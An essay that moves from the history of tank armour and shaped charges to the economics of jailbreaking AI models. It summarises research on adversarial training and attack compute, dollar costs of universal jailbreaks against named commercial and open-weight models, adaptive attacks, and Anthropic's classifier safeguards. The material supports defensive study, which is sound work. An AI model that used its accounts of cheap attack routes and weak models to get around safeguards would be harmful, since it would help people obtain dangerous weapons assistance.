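The 1939 figure comes from a rule of thumb for early armour-piercing shot at 500 to 1,000 metres, and the 1944 figure is approximate, so the ratios are only a rough guide. They vary less than the ratios for British naval guns did. Guns and armour both grew, and they seem to have done so at a similar pace, although four dates and one country's medium tanks are thin evidence.

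By 1943 the Panzer IV could carry little more armour. Its weight had grown from about 20 tons in 1940 to 23.6 tons in 1942, and the extra plates put most of their weight on the front wheels. Designers left the front of the turret thinner because the tank could not carry any more weight there, although enemy gunners often aimed at it. The Soviet Union had a similar problem with its T-34 and cancelled a programme to add plates in February 1942. Germany also built much heavier tanks. The Tiger II of 1944 had 150 mm of armour on the front of its hull but weighed nearly 70 tons.

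Adding plates to existing tanks gave less protection than the total thickness suggested. In Soviet trials in 1942, the bolts that held an extra plate burst after four hits from small guns, and the plate fell off. As on ships, two thin plates also resisted less than one thick one. Panzerworld, a reference site on German armour, describes an American test in which a 90 mm gun could pierce a single 3-inch plate from up to about 1,550 metres, and two 1.5-inch plates placed together from 2,900 metres.

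Designers could also slope the armour. The T-34's front plate was 45 mm thick and leaned back 60 degrees from upright, so a shot flying level had to go through 45 / cos 60°, or 90 mm, of steel. The slope didn't save weight in itself, because a plate at that angle must be twice as long to cover the same height and so weighs as much as an upright plate 90 mm thick. The slope of the *South Dakota*'s belt did save weight, because shells fell on it from above. On a tank, the benefit came mainly from shots that glanced off or broke when they struck at an angle.

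Gunmakers pierced thicker armour without a bigger gun by putting a narrow core of tungsten, which is very hard and dense, inside a lighter body that fitted the barrel. A core half as wide with the same energy can pierce plate about 1.4 times as thick, according to the simple formula for punching through a plate.

In Soviet trials in September 1943, ordinary shot from a 45 mm gun failed to penetrate a German assault gun with 80 mm of armour in two layers, but tungsten-cored shot penetrated it at 150 metres. Penetration was harder at longer range because the tungsten-cored shot was light for its width and soon lost speed. In 1944 Britain introduced discarding-sabot shot, whose outer body falls away just after it leaves the gun, so the core flies on with much less air resistance.

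### How a shaped charge works

Unlike all these projectiles, a shaped charge does not depend on its speed to pierce armour. It is an explosive charge with a hollow, usually lined with metal, in the end that faces the target. The explosion crushes the lining inwards and squeezes some of it into a thin jet that travels at several kilometres per second. The pressure where the jet strikes is so far above the strength of steel that the armour flows aside almost like a liquid. The jet does not melt the armour, although people often suppose it does. In May 1943 a German staff officer was still asking whether the effect was due to heat or to mechanical force, and suggested asbestos as a defence in case it was heat.

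The depth of the hole depends mainly on the jet's length and on its density relative to the armour's. The explosive supplies the jet's energy at the target, so the projectile's speed on arrival hardly matters. An ordinary shot pierces less armour at 1,000 metres than at 100, but a shaped charge pierces the same amount at both ranges. It can even work when a soldier places it on the tank by hand. Armies therefore no longer needed long, heavy guns to pierce thick armour.

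The effect behind shaped charges was known decades before anyone built practical weapons with it. *A Brief History of Shaped Charges* (Walters, 2008) describes how Charles Munroe, who worked for the US Navy, found in 1888 that letters cut into a block of explosive appeared on the steel plate beneath it. Franz Rudolf Thomanek in Germany and the Swiss inventor Henry Mohaupt independently developed practical weapons in the late 1930s. Mohaupt tried to sell his design to Britain as a secret, but the British officers who watched his tests guessed how it worked. The US Army later found that it had already turned down a similar design, because a patent of 1911 described the idea. German troops used shaped charges against the Belgian fort of Eben-Emael in May 1940, and Britain issued a shaped-charge rifle grenade that November.

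From 1943, German infantry had the Panzerfaust, a light launcher that fired a single shaped charge. Tank Archives' *The Tank's Hidden Foe* (2022) puts its penetration at up to 200 mm, enough to destroy any Allied tank. Stopping the charge with solid plate would have taken far more weight than a medium tank could carry. But the soldier had to get very close. Allied reports put the average range at about 50 yards, and the weapon became much less effective beyond 40.

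### Screens, sandbags and infantry

A thin screen in front of the armour sets off a shaped charge early, so the jet has further to travel and may stretch, bend and break up before it reaches the main plate. In one set of trials, a Panzerfaust pierced 200 mm of solid armour with no screen, 150 mm with a thin screen 11 inches in front, and 100 mm with the screen 22 inches in front. But American tests found no benefit from a screen at 12 inches, and the testers concluded that a screen had to stand 25 to 30 inches from the armour to make a real difference. Screens that far out would have made a tank too wide to cross the portable Bailey bridges on which Allied armies relied.

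Tank crews improvised protection from whatever they could find. In one Canadian test, a thin plate with a foot of sandbags behind it limited the damage to a 12 mm dent in the tank, but later trials found none of the improvised methods effective enough. Wire mesh stopped three of four charges from an early Panzerfaust but failed against the next model. In use, it tore off on rough ground and could jam the turret. A Canadian officer who studied the methods thought that logs deserved a proper test and that the others helped only the crews' morale.

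The best protection was infantry walking with the tanks, and it required no stronger armour. A Panzerfaust worked only at short range, so alert soldiers could often find the man carrying it before he fired.

### Were German side skirts meant to stop shaped charges?

From the spring of 1943, many German tanks carried thin steel sheets, called *Schürzen* or skirts, a short distance from their sides. Panzerworld quotes a summary of a meeting in February 1943 at which Hitler approved the skirts "to shield against anti-tank rifles". Soviet infantry had large numbers of these rifles, which could pierce the 30 mm side armour of German medium tanks from 300 to 500 metres. In a German trial that February, a bullet that went through the skirt from 100 metres only dented the armour behind it. These German records contradict the common explanation that the Germans designed the skirts to set off shaped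 charges early.

The German officer who suggested asbestos also provides indirect evidence. In May 1943, while the army was trying out skirts, he was looking for a defence against shaped charges but did not propose skirts.

The mistake probably began with Allied intelligence. The US Army had no anti-tank rifles, so its analysts explained the skirts in terms of weapons they knew. A wartime American bulletin, reproduced in Lone Sentry's *WWII Tactical and Technical Trends*, reported that the skirts were said to protect against shaped charges as well as small tungsten-cored ammunition.

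The bulletin was partly right about the effect. In Soviet trials in September 1943, shaped-charge shells destroyed the skirts but did little damage to the tanks behind them. Tank Archives describes this protection as a benefit the designers had not expected. Allied tests with screens suggest that the skirts would not have protected the tanks from every later weapon.

A German tank unit that tried the skirts in May 1943 concluded that their disadvantages outweighed the protection they gave. It reported that the skirts bent against obstacles, pushed mud into the running gear and blocked the crew's view to the side. They could also catch explosives that would otherwise have rolled off. In one trial, a hand grenade caught between skirt and turret blew a hole larger than a hand in the roof.

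### What destroyed tanks

Weapons that could penetrate almost any armour did not become the main cause of tank losses. *The Comparative Performance of German Anti-Tank Weapons During World War II* (Gee, 1950) collected records of 3,710 British tanks from unit war diaries. The table combines Gee's separate figures for tanks, self-propelled guns and anti-tank guns.

| Cause of loss | North Africa, 1941–43 | Italy, 1943–45 | North-west Europe, 1944–45 |
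|---|---|---|---|
| Guns of all kinds | 78.5% | 54% | 61.6% |
| Mines | 19.5% | 30% | 22.1% |
| Infantry shaped-charge weapons | 0% | 9% | 14.2% |
| Other causes | 2% | 7% | 2.1% |

Mines also avoided the thick front armour, by attacking the tracks and the floor. In all three campaigns they knocked out more tanks than infantry weapons did. But Gee estimated that the Germans needed nearly 2,000 mines for each British tank lost to a mine, on the rough assumption that they spread mines evenly along their whole front.

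A much larger American study, *Survey of Allied tank casualties in World War II*, covered 12,140 Allied tanks and gives a similar ranking. According to its summary, it counted any tank that was unavailable to fight, including those that had broken down or got stuck. Tank Archives reports that guns caused 54% of these losses, mines about 20% and infantry shaped-charge weapons 7.5%.

That last figure was higher late in the war, between 25% and 35% in Europe. The weapons had become more common and more powerful by then, but the share was highest when the Germans were retreating and had few other anti-tank weapons, so some of the rise came from a shortage of guns.

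The Allies also wrote off a smaller share of the tanks hit by shaped charges, 29% compared with 49% of those hit by German guns. The evidence on crews is mixed. In a sample of 898 tanks from the US First Army, the Dupuy Institute's *U.S. Tank Losses and Crew Casualties in World War II* (2016) attributes 13% of tank losses but 21% of crew casualties to infantry rockets. Gee's British figures don't show higher casualties from shaped charges. On average, 39% of the crew were killed or wounded in tanks lost to these weapons, compared with 40% to 48% in tanks lost to guns.

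Aircraft were less decisive against tanks than they had been against battleships. Ninth United States Army's *Destruction of German Combat Vehicles by U.S. Forces* (1945) credits ground forces with 4,381 German tanks and aircraft with 1,798. The Germans destroyed or abandoned another 2,011 themselves. These figures were wartime claims, and pilots found it especially hard to tell whether they had disabled a tank.

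### Why ships lost their heavy armour and tanks kept theirs

Range explains much of the difference. Carrier aircraft could attack a battleship from far beyond the reach of its guns, so the ship needed other aircraft to protect it. Those aircraft could also attack enemy ships, so the fleet no longer depended on the battleship, which became an expensive addition. A soldier with a Panzerfaust had to come within about 50 yards of a tank, where its escorts could shoot him. The tank remained the main weapon, and armies already had the troops to escort it.

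The older threat also declined at sea but not on land. A navy that removed its heavy belt armour gave up protection against a kind of gun that few enemies would still use. On land, guns still caused most British tank losses in 1945, and a tank without armour would also have had no protection against machine guns and shell fragments.

Tanks were also cheaper than battleships. Armies lost them by the thousand and repaired many, so they could accept a weapon that sometimes got through. The loss of one battleship could be serious for a whole navy, so even a small chance of a torpedo hit was hard to accept. It is hard to tell how much each of these causes contributed, because in each case they all favoured the same outcome.

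After the war, tank designers developed composite armour, which combines steel with other materials, and reactive armour, which disrupts a shaped charge's jet with moving plates. Both are much more effective against shaped charges than plain steel of the same weight. Tanks and anti-tank weapons therefore kept developing in response to each other after 1945, while navies were scrapping most of their battleships.

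## The cost of attack and the cost of defence in jailbreaks

Safeguards that someone can always break may still be worth having, as tank armour was, if breaking them takes enough effort or money. Researchers have measured this in computing power, hours of expert work and dollars. In laboratory experiments they can vary the effort of both attackers and defenders, but mostly with small models. Tests on public models show what it takes to beat real safeguards, but each covers only a few models at one point in time.

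### When both sides double their computing

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied who gains when attacker and defender both get more computing power. They used two families of freely available models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, with between 7.6 million and about 14 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. In six of the seven tasks, the model sorted texts into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email, and an attack succeeded if it made the model misclassify a text it had previously classified correctly. In the seventh, the model had to refuse harmful requests.

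The defence was adversarial training. In each round the researchers attacked the current model, added 200 of the attacked texts to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of the pool and ordinary texts. Five rounds cut the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. But the success rate rose smoothly as the attacker used more compute, both for models with this training and for those without it.

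To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues worked out how much computing an attacker needs to succeed on 2% of texts, and how this amount grows as the defender does more adversarial training. The relationship is roughly

attack computing = *c* · (defence computing)^*s*

where *s* is the slope of the line on a chart with logarithmic scales. If *s* is 1, an attacker has to double its computing whenever the defender does, which would be matched growth. On the spam task, *s* was below 1 for every size of Pythia model, so the attacker could keep up by less than doubling. A slope of 0.5 illustrates how much this matters over time:

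| Defence computing | Attack computing needed if *s* = 1 | Attack computing needed if *s* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 |

With a slope of 0.5, a defender who spends a hundred times as much makes the attack only ten times as expensive. If the attacker also spends a hundred times as much, it has ten times what it needs for a 2% success rate and can expect a higher rate.

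With a slope below 1, the defender falls behind if both sides increase their spending equally, but the cost of an attack could still deter attackers. Each round of training makes the attack more expensive, so an attacker with a fixed budget may eventually have to give up. The defender also trains the model once for all its users, while the attacker in these experiments had to spend separately on each text, which a universal jailbreak would make unnecessary.

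Larger models moved the whole line in the defender's favour. In the example with a slope of 0.5, if the defender uses ten times as much computing, the attacker needs about 3.2 times as much. The defender would keep pace if a larger model also raised *c* by a factor of 3.2. Howe and colleagues conclude that if the trend continues, large enough models with adversarial training could eventually take more computing to attack than to defend. This extrapolates a long way from models far smaller than those companies now sell.

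Size alone did not reliably protect a model. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, the same attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one about a fiftieth of that size. Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of protection, but each round took so much more computing that they needed more computing in total than smaller models.

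A defender also has to prepare for attacks it has not yet seen. Training against the strongest attack protected models of all sizes against a weaker one. When the researchers changed the strongest attack slightly, the large models kept most of their protection and the small ones kept less. When they changed it further, no model reliably kept its protection.

These experiments tested only one defence, without the monitoring and bans that companies add. The tasks required sorting texts into two classes, which is also what the classifiers that companies put around their models do, so the results may apply more directly to those classifiers than to the models they protect.

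### Model size and the cheapest attack

The usual measure, attack success rate within a fixed number of attempts, does not show how much effort each success took. A model that gives harmful help at once and a model that refuses nine times but complies on the tenth attempt both count as failures. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) therefore counted the arithmetic operations an attacker uses before succeeding on half of a set of 200 harmful requests. It covered several types of attack on models that write answers. The table gives the results for three sizes of Qwen2.5, in trillions of operations per request.

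| Parameters | Most expensive type of attack | Cheapest type of attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 8.2 |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 13.4 |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 22.8 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the cost of the expensive attack rose 20-fold and that of the cheap one 2.8-fold.

Most of the 20-fold rise in compute probably comes from the size of the target model. The more intensive attack uses most of its compute to run the target, and the largest model has 14 times as many parameters as the smallest, so each step should take roughly 14 times as much compute. If so, the attack needed only about 1.4 times as many steps against the largest model. The total for the less intensive attack also includes a separate model that judges the answers, and the compute used for judging does not depend on the target's size. The two increases therefore measure somewhat different things.

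An attacker would normally choose the cheaper method. The expensive attack cost 2.4 times as much as the cheap one against the smallest model and 17.5 times as much against the largest. A developer who tested only the expensive attack would report a 20-fold improvement, but most attackers would face a much smaller one.

Even the higher compute requirements were small in absolute terms. Running the more compute-intensive attack on all 200 requests took three to ten hours on a single AI chip, or one to three minutes per request. That would not deter anyone with a serious purpose, so for these small models the trend in compute matters more than the amount.

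Later training can also undo earlier protection. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested an eight-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3, at four published stages of its training:

| Stage | Success rate of the cheap attack within ten attempts | Computing to reach 50% success, in trillions of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 100% | 9.2 |
| After training on example answers | 50% | 52.4 |
| After training on preferences between answers | 67% | 40.9 |
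| After training on tasks with checkable answers | 90% | 25.7 |

The first stage of further training made the attack more than five times as expensive, but later stages undid half of that gain. Developers normally release the final version, which here was the easiest to jailbreak of the three further-trained versions.

Even training meant to improve safety had mixed results. Extra safety training for one version of the Chinese model Qwen3 reduced the success rate of one attack from 98% to 75% and of another from 86% to 83%, but raised that of a third from 36% to 67%. Similarly, Pinot and colleagues proved that defending an image classifier against one set of attacks can make it vulnerable to another.

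### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Testing a defence only with attacks that existed before it shows whether it stops those attacks, but a real attacker can study the defence and adapt. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite work by Nasr and colleagues (2025), whose adaptive attacks defeated 12 published defences. Their success rates were mostly above 90%, compared with near zero in the original tests. The Royal Navy had a similar problem before Jutland, when it tested its shells only by firing them squarely at armour plates.

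Combining defences helps, at least against attacks that already exist. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) compared 19 attacks and 15 defences and found that no single defence was best in every case. Well-chosen combinations gave substantial protection with little loss in the quality of ordinary answers. Each attacker had a fixed number of attempts and could not build up an attack over a conversation, so the combinations might do worse against an attacker without those limits.

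A second layer adds less if it fails on the same inputs as the first. If each layer independently catches 80% of attacks, 20% get past one layer, 4% past two and 0.8% past three. Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI and helped with Howe and colleagues' experiments, thinks almost any well-built layer might catch 80% or more. But in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, he added that the layers overlap a great deal, so each new one adds less. He prefers a few strong layers to many weak ones.

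The results also show how much an attacker gains by trying again. Luo and Han gave some models harmful requests without any jailbreak, and counted a failure if the model helped even once. Vicuna, an older open-weight model, helped with 58% of the requests within five attempts and 98% within 80. For Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, the figures were 5% and 9%.

If every attempt on every request had the same independent chance of success, Claude's 5% would have grown to about 56% after 80 attempts. The small rise suggests that Claude refused most requests almost every time and that a few were much easier. Repeated attempts therefore help an attacker less against such a model than the usual assumption of independent attempts implies.

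### Training an attacker and a defender together

A developer can try to find adaptive attacks before the public does. In adversarial self-play, one model learns to write attacks while another learns to resist them, and each trains against the latest version of the other. Gleave lists this among OpenAI's methods. Howe and colleagues used a simpler method of adversarial training. They generated new attacks against the current model in every round but always by the same procedure, whereas the attacker in self-play also learns new ways to attack.

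The developer can practise in private, with more computing power than most attackers have. It also controls both the attacking and the defending model, so it can fix a weakness before anyone exploits it. But the attacking model may explore only some of the possible attacks, and the defending model would then learn to resist those and remain weak against others. Howe and colleagues' models lost their protection when an attack changed enough, which suggests the danger is real.

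American armour makers made a similar mistake between the wars when they designed plates to pass the navy's test, and those plates let more damaged shells through. A developer that scores its defences against its own attacking model could do the same, so it still needs outside testers who use other methods.

### From ten minutes to weeks

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, provides the best evidence of a change over time for models in public use. Davies's figures of ten minutes and seven hours come from the institute's tests of two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. The expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose 40-fold between the two systems. The jailbreak for the first system used a weakness that was already public, while the second required a new technique.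 The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

Two tests are far too few to show that the cost will keep rising 40-fold every six months, which would be 1,600-fold in a year. Both tests also concerned biological misuse, one of the areas that companies defend most heavily. The institute saw much less progress in other areas, at some other companies and in open-weight models, and it had still broken every system it tested.

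In a public competition, more capable models were not much harder to break, and differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. The UK AI Security Institute attributes the strength of safeguards mainly to how much effort the company puts into them. This is compatible with Howe and colleagues' finding about size, because larger models gained only when they were adversarially trained.

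By the summer of 2026, according to Gleave, FAR.AI's testers needed on the order of weeks to find a universal jailbreak for one of the strongest commercial models. If that meant two 40-hour weeks, it would be more than ten times the institute's seven hours. The two organisations may have set different standards for success, so the increase is more certain than its size.

Attack costs that rise this fast don't fit a fixed balance between attack and defence. They don't fit matched growth well either, unless attackers' resources have grown as quickly. The defence has been gaining since 2024 for the best-protected subjects and the most careful companies. Expert hours may overstate this gain, because software can do some of the work and computing is often much cheaper than an expert's time.

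Jailbreaks also stop working sooner than they used to. Gleave compares them to undisclosed software flaws, which an attacker can exploit quietly for a while but the developer fixes after noticing heavy use. Developers can cheaply retrain the classifiers around a large model, while retraining the model itself is slow and expensive.

Blocking a jailbreak sooner raises the attacker's cost per harmful answer, even if finding the jailbreak takes as long as before. If an expert charges $12,000 for three weeks of work to find one, each answer costs $12 if the developer blocks the jailbreak after 1,000 answers, but $1,200 if the developer blocks it after ten.

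Gleave spent most of a decade arguing that attackers would keep the advantage in this kind of contest. He now thinks defenders can have the advantage when the attacker wants detailed harmful help over a long conversation. An attacker needs only one wrong answer to fool an image classifier, but to get useful instructions they have to keep the model cooperating for thousands of words while other systems check its reasoning and answers. The argument is plausible, and Gleave's change of mind is some evidence for it. But he also thinks a government or a rich criminal gang could still break the strongest models, and that attackers will put in more effort as models become more useful to them.

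### What it cost to break four models

FAR.AI's tests in July 2026 put a dollar cost on jailbreaking four leading models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how the group combined known techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 chosen by an expert. The attacks sought help with threats in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive and cyber. The group counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 test requests in any one area. An answer counted as a success only if it was detailed and relevant to the request, and included at least half of the harmful content on a checklist.

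| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | none found; estimated above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | none found; estimated above $14,200 |

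Expertise made a large difference where there was a weakness. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini, the shares were about 2% and 46%. The expert mostly exploited the same weak areas as the random attacks, but more effectively.

The averages of $58 and $278 are total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. An attacker who needs only one, but wants to be sure it is reliable, has to pay for extra checks. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding and confirming one would cost $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the area. The exception is biology, where the random attacks produced no universal jailbreak for either model.

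The figure of $14,200 is a lower limit from a search that found no working attack. If three in every 1,000 attacks worked, the chance that 1,000 random ones would all fail would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below three in 1,000. They convert that limit into a minimum average cost for a search of this kind. They give the same figure for biology on Grok and Gemini, so it reflects the size of the test more than the strength of a particular model. A larger test that also found nothing would produce a higher figure.

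A different kind of attacker might pay much less or much more than $14,200. The test left out attacks that adapt to the target, which Timm and colleagues describe as especially effective against the strongest models but more expensive to run. The dollar figures are also for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they exclude the cost of building it. When Timm and colleagues varied their assumptions, the prices changed but the ranking of the models did not. An attacker who skipped the quick first check and fully tested every candidate would pay between $719 and $954 for Grok, several times the original estimate.

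Compared with human judges, the automated scoring system also missed about 24% of successful jailbreaks and counted about 2% of failures as successes, so it probably made the models look somewhat safer than they were. It did not check whether the harmful answers were correct. Some earlier research found that jailbreaks made a model's answers worse, which would have been a further protection, but Timm and colleagues cite newer work in which this effect disappears as models become more capable.

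Newer models did not always have better safeguards. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four areas the newer model had at least as many as the old one. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, resisted all the attacks, as did their successors. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, every weakness the testers found belonged to a known class of attack for which a defence already existed.

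The large differences between companies are therefore mainly a matter of effort. Gleave estimates that a company needs about a year to develop reliable safeguards for a new area. Companies started with biology, which would explain why Grok and Gemini did well there and badly on chemical weapons and explosives. Harmful questions are also easier to separate from harmless ones in biology than in chemistry, where the same manufacturing knowledge has many legitimate uses.

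### The weakest model that can do the job

An attacker who fails with one model can try another, so they only have to pay the lowest price among the models capable enough to help. If the four models FAR.AI tested could all help equally well with some crime, that price would be about $58, however strong Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards were.

Open-weight models are often even easier to jailbreak. Gleave reports that FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to jailbreak one. In May 2026 the group attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, and *Security Stress Test* (2026) gives success rates between 98% and 100% in every area tested. A publicly available jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model worked unchanged, so anyone who already had it could break the new model with almost no effort.

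Good results on plain requests are little evidence that a model lacks this weakness. In FAR.AI's tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, gave harmful help on only 0.3% of direct requests. Under attack the rate reached 99.4%, as Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine report in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026). They published the result in November 2026, four months after FAR.AI found models that resisted all the attacks in its July test.

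Strong safeguards make the most difference when only the most capable models can do what the attacker wants. The UK AI Security Institute points out that any given ability gets cheaper to build into a model over time, so less protected models eventually acquire it. In 2025 it estimated that the best open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best commercial ones, and the gap had been narrowing. Safeguards can therefore deter some attackers from the most advanced misuse for only a limited period, which governments and companies can use to prepare for the misuse that will follow.

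Companies could also raise the price of failed attempts. Resellers now make it easy to replace a banned account. Gleave suggests requiring a deposit of perhaps $500 for access to the newest models, which users would lose if they were banned before spending it. If one failure in ten led to a ban, the deposit would add about $50 to the average cost of a failed attempt. At the same ban rate, having to replace a $40 account would add only $4. The deposit would matter to an attacker who needed hundreds of attempts, but someone using an open-weight model at home would not have to pay it.

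We cannot tell from prices alone how many people who want harmful help are deterred, but at least one group has made the effort to get it. According to The Cognitive Revolution's account of the interview, research at Cambridge found that the Nigerian militant group Boko Haram had used language models to develop explosives and had trained other cells to jailbreak the models.

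## What stronger safeguards cost the defender

Stronger safeguards burden defenders as well as attackers. Navies devoted a quarter or more of a battleship's weight to armour, and AI safeguards block some harmless requests, require extra computing and slow down answers. The delay is the easiest of these to limit. Anthropic's classifiers check an answer while the model is writing it and cut it off if it turns harmful, so users don't have to wait for the whole text before they can start reading.

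### False alarms when attacks are rare

A classifier typically scores each request by how harmful it looks and blocks those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but blocks more harmless requests. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, 100 of them harmful. The figures below are invented.

| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful share of everything blocked |
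|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 20 | 100 | 44% |
| Medium | 95 | 5 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Low | 99 | 1 | 10,000 | 1% |

With the low threshold, the classifier is right about 99% of harmful requests and 99% of harmless ones. Yet 99 out of every 100 requests it blocks are harmless, because harmless requests are 10,000 times as common as harmful ones. Each further gain in safety also means blocking more harmless requests per extra attack caught. Lowering the threshold from high to medium blocks 60 more harmless requests for each extra attack caught, and lowering it from medium to low blocks 2,250 more.

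Raising a classifier's threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through, and lowering it does the opposite. A better classifier can reduce both kinds of error, as better steel stopped heavier shells without being thicker. So a company that reports fewer false alarms may have improved its classifier or may only have raised the threshold.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on these costs. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what users may and may not ask about. It allows explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model writes many permitted and forbidden requests and answers, and the researchers use them to train two classifiers, one to read requests and one to read answers.

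They first tested a prototype on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offering outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it, though the true figure could be from about 3,200 to 7,400. Nobody found a single technique that got all ten questions answered in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website, far too much for a commercial product.

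For the next version, the researchers built the classifiers from a smaller model, described harmless subjects more fully in the constitution and reset the thresholds. They tested it with automatically generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons, of which 86% succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing by 23.7%. In the sample of 5,000 conversations, the rise in refusals was about 19 conversations, too few to be statistically significant. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise on questions about chemistry, so people who work near a dangerous subject face a larger increase in refusals than the average user.

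The thousands of hours of human testing and the low refusal rate belong to different systems, and determined people had not yet attacked the one that refused less. In February 2025 Anthropic put a system protecting against chemical-weapons questions online for a week. According to its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the same research, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get eight questions answered. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

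The participants had two advantages over real attackers. They could use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week instead of repairing them. Such tests also cost the defender money. Anthropic paid out $95,000 for the prototype trial and $55,000 to the four winners of the public one.

### A cheaper second generation

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the system in three steps. First, they used a single classifier that reads each answer together with the request, since an answer can look innocent on its own. This took 50% more computing. They then added a classifier that needed less computing to screen all traffic and pass only about a tenth of it to the first one. Finally, they replaced the screening classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the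 model has already calculated while writing its answer, which takes almost no extra computing.

In the table, a serious weakness is a technique that got more than five of eight harmful questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing, relative to the first row | Serious weaknesses found | Weaknesses per million attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
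|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of request and answer | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer read together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 8.8 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier added in front | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe in front | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The last system needs about a twenty-ninth as much computing as the first, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run the model.

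The gain in protection is less certain, because the testers found so few weaknesses. If the last system had been no better than the first, testers would have been expected to find about 3.7 weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system without finding a universal jailbreak. However, experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version without the probe, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

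Anthropic also reports that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% is the rise in refusals from the 2025 sample, which was not statistically significant. Cunningham and colleagues' comparison starts from 0.073%, a fall of about a third. Both intermediate systems refused fewer harmless requests than the final one.

### The falling price of protection

The computation that AI safeguards need for a given level of protection has fallen much faster than the thickness of armour that ships needed. By Breemer's most generous figure, an inch of Krupp plate was worth 2.7 inches of wrought iron, an improvement that took more than thirty years from the launch of the *Gloire*. Anthropic cut the computation its classifiers needed 29-fold in about a year. Some of that reduction came from newer small models and more efficient software rather than from the design of the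 classifiers, but the company benefits from all of it.

Navies used much of the weight they saved with better steel to cover more of the hull, and Anthropic has likewise extended its classifiers to more subjects. The 2025 systems covered questions about a few kinds of weapon. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, its classifiers covered hacking, most of biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a rival model on Fable 5's answers. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said only that these safeguards were triggered in less than 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so this figure isn't directly comparable with 0.05% of requests. But because the classifiers covered so many more subjects, users probably triggered them more often than before, even though each check now took little computation.

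Other kinds of oversight still take a lot of computing. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI estimated that continuously monitoring its own research systems adds about 20% to the computing the monitored work needs. That monitoring is meant to detect misbehaviour by the models, not jailbreaks by customers.

### The safety margin of Claude Fable 5

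The safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that Fable 5's classifiers block, is also meant to make small bypasses useless.

Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and every dangerous request should score 80 or more. If the company blocks scores of 80 and above, a trick that lowers the score by 10 lets through dangerous requests that should score 80 to 89. If it blocks scores of 50 and above, the same trick lets through only harmless requests that should score 50 to 59, and an attacker needs a trick that lowers the score by more than 30. But the lower threshold also blocks honest users' harmless requests that score from 50 to 79. Torpedo bulges protected battleships with a similar margin.

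The margin gives no such protection against a universal jailbreak that makes the classifier rate harmful content as entirely harmless. Anthropic relies instead on the difficulty of finding such a jailbreak and on its monitoring to detect heavy use.

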